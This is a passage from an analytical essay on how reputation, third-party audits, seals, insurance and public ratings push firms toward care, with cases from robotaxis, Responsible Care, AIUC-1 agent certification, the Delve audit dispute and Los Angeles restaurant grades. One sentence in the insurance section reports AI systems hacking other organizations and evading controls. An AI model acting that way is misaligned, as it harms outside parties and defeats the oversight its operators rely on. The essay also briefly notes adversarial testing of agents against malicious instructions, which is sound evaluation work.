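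Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. They describe Waymo as cautious in its expansion, voluntarily open and the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results, Tesla has often been accused of using its customers as testers, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. Uber had to sell its unit and Cruise closed, while Waymo became the market leader.

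Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety was part of the reason, which is plausible, but four companies are too few to establish it, especially as they also differed in money and technology. Tesla has not dropped out either. It now runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas, according to Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, an essay by a neurosurgeon who studies trust in autonomous systems.

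Most of Cruise's punishment came from regulators. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over, failed to detect her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise had not caused the first collision, but its report to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended its permits for driverless cars, and Cruise later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of federal oversight. Several of its leaders resigned, and its owner, General Motors, eventually wound it down.

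When California suspended Cruise's permits, the company lost its driverless business there all at once, without riders having to decide anything. The effect was roughly the same as when all of a firm's customers leave, as they do in Klein and Leffler. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", which is hard to reconcile, in Cruise's case, with their view that losing its license was a big part of why the company fell behind.

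Riders who wanted the safest company would have had trouble identifying it. American companies must report crashes that involve automated driving, but not how many miles their cars travel. If one company has 50 crashes in 100 million miles and another has 10 in 5 million, the second has four times the crash rate, but it looks five times safer to someone who sees only the number of crashes.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't compare its crash rate with those of its rivals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used the mileage to compare Waymo with human drivers, after discarding about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often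 than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

By the unraveling argument, the silence of rivals Tesla and Amazon's Zoox should count against them, yet both are running robotaxi services. Their silence could also be innocent because, as Slotkin points out, both services are newer and may not have driven enough miles for a useful comparison.

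Waymo's good average safety record did not protect it from regulators. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in May 2026 and nearly 3,900 in June. The June recall was for a software fault that could send cars into closed freeway construction zones, and Waymo temporarily stopped driving on highways.

In November, several Waymo cars entered another construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Later that month it issued two safety recalls on the same day, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according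 to Carscoops. California acted before the dangerous practice injured anyone, whereas customers who learn only from accidents would have reacted later, if at all.

Riders don't seem to have deserted Waymo. On November 18, it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, up from about 400,000 at an earlier date, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*. The growth could partly reflect service in new areas, so it does not prove that no one left. Many riders also had a good reason to stay, since Waymo estimated that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the 271.3 million driverless miles it had recorded by June 2026.

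Visible incidents can also mislead the public about how careful a company is. When a power failure shut off traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, people shared videos of Waymo cars stopped at intersections, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. As Slotkin explains, the cars had stopped because Waymo designed them to ask a remote team for help when in doubt. Waymo had planned poorly, and the team could not keep up with the requests. But the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash. A company that worried only about its image might respond by making its cars stop and ask for help less often.

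Self-driving cars therefore give some support to the claim that companies benefit from visible care, but the evidence that customers rewarded it is weak. Many of the people at risk are pedestrians and other drivers, who are not choosing a robotaxi company. Regulators can act on their behalf, and the threat of losing a permit gives a company a reason to be careful even if its riders never ask about safety.

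### Social media and harms without a clear cause

Social media is the opposite case in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison. Users can see their own feeds, but they can't easily tell how the product has affected them. If a teenager who uses three apps starts sleeping badly, the cause might be one of the apps, all of them together or something at school, and leaving one app may not show which. The chance of tracing this kind of harm to a company is close to zero, so under the reputation condition the company risks almost nothing.

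The rewards for attracting attention, on the other hand, come quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor write that TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations in their feeds, and that social media companies have arguably given safety too little weight. Regulators were slow to act, which fits the attribution argument because they also need evidence of which product caused the harm. But advertisers provide much of social media's revenue, so a user's dissatisfaction may matter less to a social media company than a passenger's would to a robotaxi company.

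### When outsiders blame the whole industry

In July 2026, the head of NHTSA, the US road safety agency, wrote to the entire self-driving industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, Claims Journal reported. The public may also treat one firm's failure as evidence about everyone who uses AI. Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm they are dealing with. If they don't, a firm that lowers its quality reduces future sales for the whole industry but bears only part of the loss.

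Suppose exposure of a careless firm would cost 190 in future profits, as in the second row of the table above, but clients blame all ten bookkeeping firms in a town equally. The careless firm then loses 19 and saves 20 by dropping its checks. It would drop them even if exposure were certain, and the other nine firms would lose 171 between them because of its carelessness. A firm would have a reason to keep its checks only if it bore more than 20 of the 190. Shared blame therefore weakens the incentive to keep checks most in lines of business with many small firms.

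Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the working paper for an article published in 1996, explained how a group's reputation forms and why it can last. He treats that reputation as the average of what the group's members have done. It matters when outsiders know something about a member's record and fill the gaps with what they believe about the group. If they could see each member's past perfectly, they would ignore the group's reputation and judge each member separately, while if they could see none of it, no member would have an incentive to protect the group's name.

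In Tirole's model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whichever benefits them more. Each period, everyone meets a new partner, who might find out about past cheating. The partner can offer a valuable task that requires trust or a less valuable one that limits the damage from cheating. A bank faces a similar choice when it decides whether to accept payments from bookkeeping firms' agents immediately or hold them for confirmation.

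Suppose bookkeepers are hard to hire for a year, and many firms let their agents work unchecked. Those firms now have damaged track records, so they gain less from returning to careful work. Banks become suspicious of bookkeeping firms in general and hold payments from new firms too. Care now earns the new firms little trust, so they also cut it, which justifies the banks' suspicion. In Tirole's example, this cycle continues long after the original offenders have left. A brief crackdown doesn't end it, because banks need to see good behavior for some time before they trust the group again. Tirole presents this as a suggestive example, not a general law.

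Groups can limit the damage by removing careless members. Tirole notes that car buyers do not know who assembled their car, but the manufacturer can find out and fire a careless worker. An association of bookkeeping firms could similarly inspect its members' logs and expel those that skip their checks.

Guilds did something like this for centuries. Kranton describes medieval European guilds carrying out spot inspections, hearing complaints and expelling dishonest members. In fourteenth-century Fez, many guilds displayed defective articles on a pillory with the maker's name. Guilds also restricted competition, for instance by limiting the number of apprentices and forbidding work after nightfall. In terms of the reputation condition, inspections made cheats more likely to be caught, and limits on competition gave them more profit to lose.

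Kranton recounts that after the American Medical Association gained control over entry to the profession, the average quality of medical practice improved dramatically, but the number of physicians fell and their average real income more than doubled. An association that made agents safer by keeping new firms out might similarly leave customers with fewer firms to choose from and higher prices.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

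The American chemical industry tried to police itself without such strong powers. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that people who didn't live near a plant made little distinction between chemical companies. In 1989, the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts.

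Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on how much pollution a company could release. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outside body had to check their reports. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so at the time of the study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

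King and Lenox tested two predictions. Members might improve faster than other companies, because they could learn from one another and embarrass those that lagged. Alternatively, polluting companies might join to shield themselves from criticism and then do little. The researchers used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of production.

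Large companies, well-known companies and those that specialized in chemicals were more likely to belong, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to belong, and King and Lenox found no evidence that the program made its members improve faster.

The study was not an experiment, since companies chose whether to belong. Toxic emissions are also only part of what the program covered, so improvements such as better preparation for accidents would not appear in these figures. Even so, the comparison accounted for differences in size, sector and existing pollution, and is fairly good evidence that a shared code isn't enough on its own. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the industry as a whole had been reducing pollution,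 mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

A code might even make careful firms harder to recognize. King and Lenox warn that common standards can act as a "smoke screen". Without them, companies would respond to criticism in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. If Alder and Birch both displayed an association's badge for responsible use of agents, and the association checked neither, a client might conclude that both reviewed their payments.

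The nuclear power industry's association put more pressure on its members. Twice, it gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs draw on pressure from regulators or campaign groups and need clear, impartial evaluation, often by third parties. By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's original codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program that outsiders had to verify.

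## Certificates, audits and insurance

The chemical industry eventually required outsiders to verify part of its program. In many markets where buyers can't judge quality, an auditor inspects a firm and awards a seal so that each client doesn't have to inspect the firm too. A client who couldn't understand Alder's logs can still look for a seal on its website. How reliably the seal identifies a careful firm depends on how many careless firms also have one.

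### How a seal rewards care

In the earlier example, buyers value careful work at 100 a job and careless work at 45, and care costs the firm 20. Suppose half the firms are careful and an auditor examines every firm. The auditor passes 90 percent of the careful firms and fails the rest because of bad luck or poor records. It also passes 30 percent of the careless firms, perhaps because they tidied up before the visit.

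Three quarters of the firms with a seal are then careful, so buyers pay them 86.25 a job. Only one in eight of the firms without a seal is careful, and buyers pay those 51.88. Care raises a firm's chance of getting the seal from 30 to 90 percent, so on average it earns the firm 60 percent of the difference between the two prices. That is about 20.60 a job, which just covers the cost of care.

In general, care brings in

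(*a* − *b*) × (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

where *a* is the share of careful firms that pass, *b* is the share of careless firms that pass, *P*₁ is the price with a seal and *P*₀ is the price without one.

| Careless firms that pass | Price with a seal | Price without | What care brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.50 | 50.50 | 35.20 |
| 30% | 86.25 | 51.88 | 20.63 |
| 50% | 80.36 | 54.17 | 10.48 |

Leniency hurts careful firms in two ways, because the seal adds less to the price and careless firms are more likely to get it. Care stops being profitable once more than about 31 percent of careless firms pass the audit. A fairly small drop in an auditor's standards can therefore turn a race to the top into a race to the bottom, even if buyers don't notice the drop. If buyers kept paying 86.25 with the seal and 51.88 without it while half the careless firms passed, care would bring in only 13.75.

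The reward also depends on how common careful firms are. When they are rare, buyers suspect that a firm with a seal passed by luck. Buyers trust firms without a seal almost as much when nearly every firm is careful. If 30 percent of careless firms pass, being careful is profitable only while between about 45 and 74 percent of firms are careful. A market that starts with half its firms careful would drift up toward 74 percent, while one that starts at 40 percent would lose its careful firms. If half of careless firms pass, being careful never brings in more than about 11, however many firms are careful.

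### Why auditors become lenient

The firm that wants the seal usually chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose a rival auditor passes 50 percent of careless firms instead of 30 percent, and clients can't tell the two seals apart. At the prices above, a careless firm would gain about 6.90 a job by switching to the rival. Careful firms may also prefer a lenient auditor, since it is less likely to fail them by mistake. Clients would lose from the switch, but they don't choose the auditor.

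A strict auditor could stay in business if buyers knew it was strict and paid more for its seal. But the thoroughness of an audit is also a credence quality, so a client who can't tell whether Alder reviews its payments probably can't tell how thoroughly an auditor checked Alder either.

A certifier with no rivals could be strict, but it may still prefer to reveal little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri analyzed a monopoly certifier that sets a fee and decides in advance how much of what it learns to publish. He found that it may reveal only whether a seller meets a minimum standard, and that it can keep much of the benefit for itself.

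In a simple example, buyers value three firms' work at 100, 60 and 45 a job, and a certifier charges every firm it certifies the same fee. If it publishes each firm's exact quality, it can charge at most 47.50, and only the best firm will pay. If it gives the best two firms the same badge, buyers pay 80 for work from either of them and 45 for work from the third, so the certifier can charge both firms 35 and collect 70. The best firm then earns nothing extra for being better than the middle one, so it has no reason to stay better.

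Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But in his model, buyers understand each certifier's rules. Certifiers have less reason to compete on strictness when clients can't tell a strict seal from a lax one.

### Web seals and factory audits

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) used independent safety data to compare websites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. The sites with the seal were less trustworthy on average. Issuers did little to verify applicants, and Edelman argues that this attracted the sites that had most to hide.

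An auditor that passes everyone can produce this pattern. Suppose half of all firms are careful, and 80 percent of careless firms but only 40 percent of careful firms apply for its seal. Then only a third of firms with the seal are careful, compared with three quarters of those without it. A well-informed client should then avoid firms with the seal.

Better incentives for auditors can help. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

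For two years, the researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements (back-checking). Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the limits. These plants also reduced their emissions.

This is strong evidence that firms behave better when they can no longer count on a friendly auditor. The researchers changed several things at once, so the main comparison does not show how much each one contributed. A regulator also received the reports and could punish the plants, whereas only buyers can penalize a firm under a voluntary seal. An inspector can also remeasure a chimney's emissions more easily than a bookkeeper's attention, although planting a few bad invoices would be a reasonable back-check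 at Alder.

### Paying private regulators of AI

A payer that wants honest audits also has to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this choice in a proposed "regulatory market", where the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. In the model, a private regulator can invest in good tests or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see which it chose before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

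In the model, paying a regulator a bounty for every unsafe company it catches fails to keep companies safe. Companies behave safely when they face a regulator with good tests, so that regulator catches nobody and earns no bounties. In the main example, good tests cost the regulator 1 for each company it oversees, so it does better to skip them, and the companies then go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which means paying every regulator, then taking the money back if the government finds unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. If the payment is 1.2 and good tests cost 1, a regulator that invests in them deters unsafe conduct, keeps the payment and gains 0.2, while one that doesn't invest loses the payment and gains nothing. Regulators therefore do better by investing in good tests as long as the payment is larger than the cost.

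This works only if better tests can change what companies do. If companies would be unsafe regardless, a private regulator would lose money by investing in tests that detect 60 percent of them. Larger payments would persuade it to invest anyway, but the model predicts that they would also slow companies down when the risks are low. Private regulators reduce how much checking the government has to do, but it must still find some of the failures they miss, much as the inspectors in Gujarat did.

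These results come from a model, not from data, but they are a useful warning to anyone who would pay auditors by the number of careless firms they expose. The warning applies less to the whistleblower bounties that Brundage proposes, because Birch's staff would learn about a false claim through their work, without having to invest in tests.

### Certificates for AI agents

A buyer who asks a supplier about its AI agents today may receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate, or some combination of these. AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and deals specifically with agents, while the other two are broader and better established.

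| Document | What it examines | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A service provider's general controls, such as those that protect customers' data | Accounting firms, under the rules of the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The system an organization uses to manage its AI | Accredited certification bodies |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent's behavior and safeguards, including its resistance to malicious instructions and unauthorized actions | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup |

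AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability. Schellman, an audit firm, became the first authorized auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Schellman collects evidence about a company's controls and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. In the tests, AIUC deliberately tries to make the agent misbehave, using thousands of scenarios derived from real incidents.

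AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the company's operational, legal and technical controls once a year. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, announced that certified companies could display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. The registry already accepted ISO 42001 certificates.

Testing on this scale addresses one of the main difficulties clients face, which is that they see few important payments. An agent that passed 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure would probably fail fewer than one in 1,000 such scenarios, by the rule of three. Birch's client would need more than six years to see that many important payments. The comparison is imperfect, because an agent that resists attacks may still misread an ordinary invoice. Quarterly tests also suit agents that change every few months. But the audit is annual,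 so a firm could stop reviewing payments soon after it and go unnoticed for most of a year.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser identifies further gaps in the certification. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company that sells the agent decides what to submit, including which tools and data connections. The company also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls that require judgment. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which version of the agent the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

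Even a perfect test of the agent would not distinguish Alder from Birch, because both use the same agent. An ISO 42001 certificate is more useful here, since a firm that uses AI can be certified for how it manages that use. But a firm can have an adequate management system and still have a tired bookkeeper who doesn't read the invoices.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, authorizes the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's objection that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings, where agencies earn their fees from the companies they rate. Those fees were one reason many ratings were too generous before the 2008 financial crisis.

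AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC does bear those losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that certifying a careless company's agent would earn AIUC $10,000 in fees and add $30,000 to expected insurance claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it should refuse the certificate. If other insurers paid more than two thirds of the claims, or the company bought the certificate without the insurance, AIUC would make money by certifying the agent.

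*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC was already working with insurance partners when it launched, so it matters a good deal how much risk those partners carry. AIUC could also certify a mediocre agent and charge a high premium to insure it. Buyers would then learn more from the premium than from the certificate. Publishing the premiums, or the claims on certified agents, would make the founders' reply easier to check.

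### The Delve affair

A 2026 dispute over Delve, an American startup, concerned whether hundreds of audits were genuine. Delve, founded in 2023 and later valued by investors at $300 million, sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security certifications in days instead of months.

In March 2026, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), written by former customers under a shared pseudonym, accused the company Delve of selling fake compliance. It alleged that Delve supplied evidence of tests and board meetings that never happened, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent clients to firms that signed without checking. The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate. All 259 reports of the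 more demanding kind, which covers whether controls worked over a period of time, had the same conclusion with the same word missing.

Delve denied the allegations. It said that independent auditors, not Delve, issued the reports, that customers could choose their own auditor, and that the allegedly fake evidence was standard templates. In a video in April, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

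Shared wording is weak evidence on its own, because auditors commonly use templates. The more serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before clients submitted any evidence, which using a template would not justify. DeepDelver is also an anonymous and angry former customer, although the published account includes the unflattering admission that their own company adopted security policies they knew were inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them.

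If the allegations are true, they closely fit the theory of lenient auditors. DeepDelver's company wanted a report so that it could sell to larger customers, and the report would let it do so whether or not anyone had tested its controls. Delve first asked for $15,000. When the company threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing (simulated attacks by security experts). Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testing, that would have been only $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company could have taken the low price as a warning, but the larger customers who relied on the report would not normally have seen it.

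Those customers were badly placed to notice anything else, because each would have received only one report, and a missing word in one report looks like a typing error. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of reports. The AICPA's peer reviewers, who check the work of accounting firms, can make such comparisons. Marek Tekieli writes in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that the reviewers were told to look for identical risk assessments and tests across clients.

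Soon after the allegations became public, Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory and asked the founders to leave. Customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow also announced moves to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Reputation should punish firms this way, but here it did so only after a leak, and customers acted on accusations that no court had tested.

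The legal dispute grew out of a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. Hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI services, and used it to get into Mercor's systems. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its security certifications through Delve. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* reports that contractors filed five lawsuits against Mercor in the first week of April, and that one of the suits over the breach also named Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants. Tekieli reports that a class action naming Delve was filed in a federal court in California on April 21.

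The allegations were still unproven in late May (Chio, 2026, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*). The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that Delve caused their losses. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for only about 40 minutes, and an honest audit might not have stopped the attack. If the claim succeeds, though, companies that help produce certificates could owe money to people who never bought one. These companies would then have a reason to care whether the certificates were true, even when their customers did not.

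### What insurers can see

An insurer pays when things go wrong, so it has its own reason to find out how careful a firm is. Suppose Alder and Birch promise to refund bad payments, as in the earlier example, and each buys insurance to cover the refunds. The table is based on the earlier costs of reviews and refunds, and on the assumptions that premiums exactly cover the expected refunds and that the two firms have the same number of clients.

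| Yearly cost per client | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $960 | $0 |
| Premium if the insurer can see care | $240 | $2,400 |
| **Total** | **$1,200** | **$2,400** |
| Premium if the insurer cannot see care | $1,320 | $1,320 |
| **Total, including reviews** | **$2,280** | **$1,320** |

If the insurer can see who reviews payments, Birch would save money by hiring a bookkeeper. If it can't and charges both firms the same premium, insurance lets Birch make the refund promise for less than Alder can, so the promise no longer signals care.

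Alder might also decline to pay $1,320 for insurance against losses of $240. If careful firms left, the premium would rise toward $2,400, and the insurer would mostly cover careless firms. Akerlof gave health insurance for older people as an example of the same problem.

Insurers can limit the damage by leaving part of each loss with the firm. If Birch had to pay about 45 percent of every refund itself, it would save money by reviewing payments even if the insurer knew nothing about its habits. Insurers can also raise premiums after claims. A firm like Birch with 200 clients should have about 48 bad payments a year, compared with about five at a firm like Alder, so an insurer would soon see from its claims that it was less careful. But with only ten clients, it would have about a 9 percent chance of a year without claims.

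Inspection is the most direct method. An insurer can require logs, test an agent or refuse to cover firms without human review, and a small client benefits even if it doesn't know about these checks. But insurers also depend on what firms disclose. For example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, could compare Waymo with human drivers only because Waymo had published its mileage.

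Insurance also covers only the losses that a contract or the law makes the firm pay. If Birch owes nothing to the supplier whose payment went astray, the supplier's loss does not affect Birch's premium. In the laboratory market described earlier, sellers served buyers far better when they had to solve the buyer's problem. Insurance can pass on the pressure from that kind of obligation only to firms that are already liable.

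### Insurance for agents

When AIUC launched in July 2025, it offered insurance against harm caused by agents, with premiums that would depend on how safe each agent was. A policy might pay, for example, if a sales agent exposed customers' personal data or a financial assistant gave wrong tax information. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that agents that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. Kvist, who hopes to sell this insurance, also predicted a $500 billion market by 2030.

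The airbag comparison fits an agent's built-in safeguards, because an airbag stays in the car after the owner buys the policy and an insurer can easily confirm that it is there. Human review is more like careful driving, which an insurer must infer from accidents or monitor continuously. Agents already record what they do, which could make such monitoring cheap for insurers, but the records would not show how closely a person had reviewed the work.

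Insurers became more worried in 2026. In October, Prickett (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* that insurers expected multi-million-dollar claims if people sued AI developers over their systems' misconduct. Cases of AI systems hacking other organizations and evading controls had raised concern about the liability of developers and of the firms that use their systems. Agents are also hard to insure because many firms rely on the same few models. A fault in one model could produce claims from hundreds of policyholders in the same week, including careful ones, so an insurer can't rely on premiums from firms without claims to pay for the losses of others.

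An insurer that cannot judge these risks may prefer to exclude them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the firm to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it more reason to be careful if it knows that it isn't covered and has the money to pay. A small firm like Birch might assume that its ordinary policy still applied. It might also be unable to pay if one faulty instruction misdirected payments for many clients at once. Those clients would then bear most of the loss, although they were no better able than the insurer to see how Birch supervised its agent.

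## Public ratings and compulsory disclosure

Firms choose whether to buy a seal or an insurance policy, but a government can inspect every firm and publish the results, or order firms to publish them. In the earlier example, care paid for itself once buyers had more than about a 36 percent chance of learning how careful a firm was. Posting a grade in every firm's window could raise that chance for all buyers at once. Los Angeles tried this with its restaurants.

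### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for many years without showing diners the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put the results in restaurant windows. Starting January 16, 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card after its next inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its score instead of a letter.

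Restaurants had been inspected before, so the main change was that diners could see the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used inspection records and confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Every restaurant was due to get a card, so there was no permanent comparison group. But inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants got cards months before others. The county's 88 cities could also decide when, or whether, to make posting compulsory.

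The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the period, but most of this rise had causes other than the cards. Jin and Leslie attribute about 8 points to a new scoring system in July 1997, which removed the inspectors' overall impression from the score, and about 2 points to another change in March 1998. Compulsory cards added 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent.

Diners also responded to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and lowered it by about 1 percent at those with a C. Average revenue was roughly $260,000 a year, so an A brought in about $13,000 more in annual sales than a B. The gain in profit would have been smaller, but restaurants now had a new reason to clean.

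Where posting was optional, restaurants' scores still rose by 3.9 percent. That looks like unraveling, in which firms disclose voluntarily because customers take nondisclosure as a bad sign. Jin and Leslie are cautious about this interpretation because restaurants may have been preparing for compulsory posting. An A raised revenue by 3.3 percent in these cities, less than where posting was compulsory. News coverage had emphasized the compulsory rule without explaining that many cities had not adopted it, so diners may not have known what a missing card meant.

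In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, although franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share. The effect of reputation also depended on the number of repeat customers in an area. Grade cards still brought a significant improvement in hygiene beyond what reputation had achieved.

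How a grade reaches customers also matters, because they are more likely to use the same information when it is hard to miss. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one.

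### The dispute over food poisoning

Higher scores might reflect cleaner kitchens, or inspectors who were more lenient because a B could cost a restaurant thousands of dollars. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital records from 1995 to 1999, which inspectors could not influence. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also compared these admissions with those for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, in case hospital admissions had changed for unrelated reasons. They estimated that the cards reduced food-related admissions by about 20 percent.

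Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the debates they examined. They had planned to build on the finding in a Seattle trial, but food-related admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20 percent effect reliably. They therefore returned to Los Angeles, using hospital data for 1983 to 2009 and separate records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report.

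The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced. Contamination at a single large egg ranch appears to have been the main cause. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region, including in Los Angeles's neighbor Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

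| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues reran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998, and found an apparent effect there of about the same size.

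Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the statistical model. After the cards arrived, food-related admissions fell by about 17 percent both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8 or 9 percent in both. Grading therefore seems to have made no difference. But the original model used a single trend for both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, that trend was a fall of about 5 percent, so the estimated effect of the cards included much of the decline that Los Angeles shared with the rest of the region. The estimate was a reduction of about 24 percent, which disappeared in a model with a separate trend for each kind of illness.

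In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledge that the difference is pronounced only when Los Angeles is compared with the center and north of the state, and is insignificant when it is compared with the rest of the south. They suggest that the Los Angeles rules may also have improved restaurants nearby, which could have happened, for example, through chains with branches in several counties. But Orange County's salmonella rate had already fallen by 18 percent in 1996, so the egg outbreak is a simpler explanation for much of the decline.

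The reanalysis does not prove that the cards had no effect on health. In the working paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note that the better designs could miss even a substantial effect. They did not examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that scores rose and diners responded still stands. But nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill, and without the hospital result it is harder to rule out that lenient inspectors explain the higher scores.

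### Crash-test ratings

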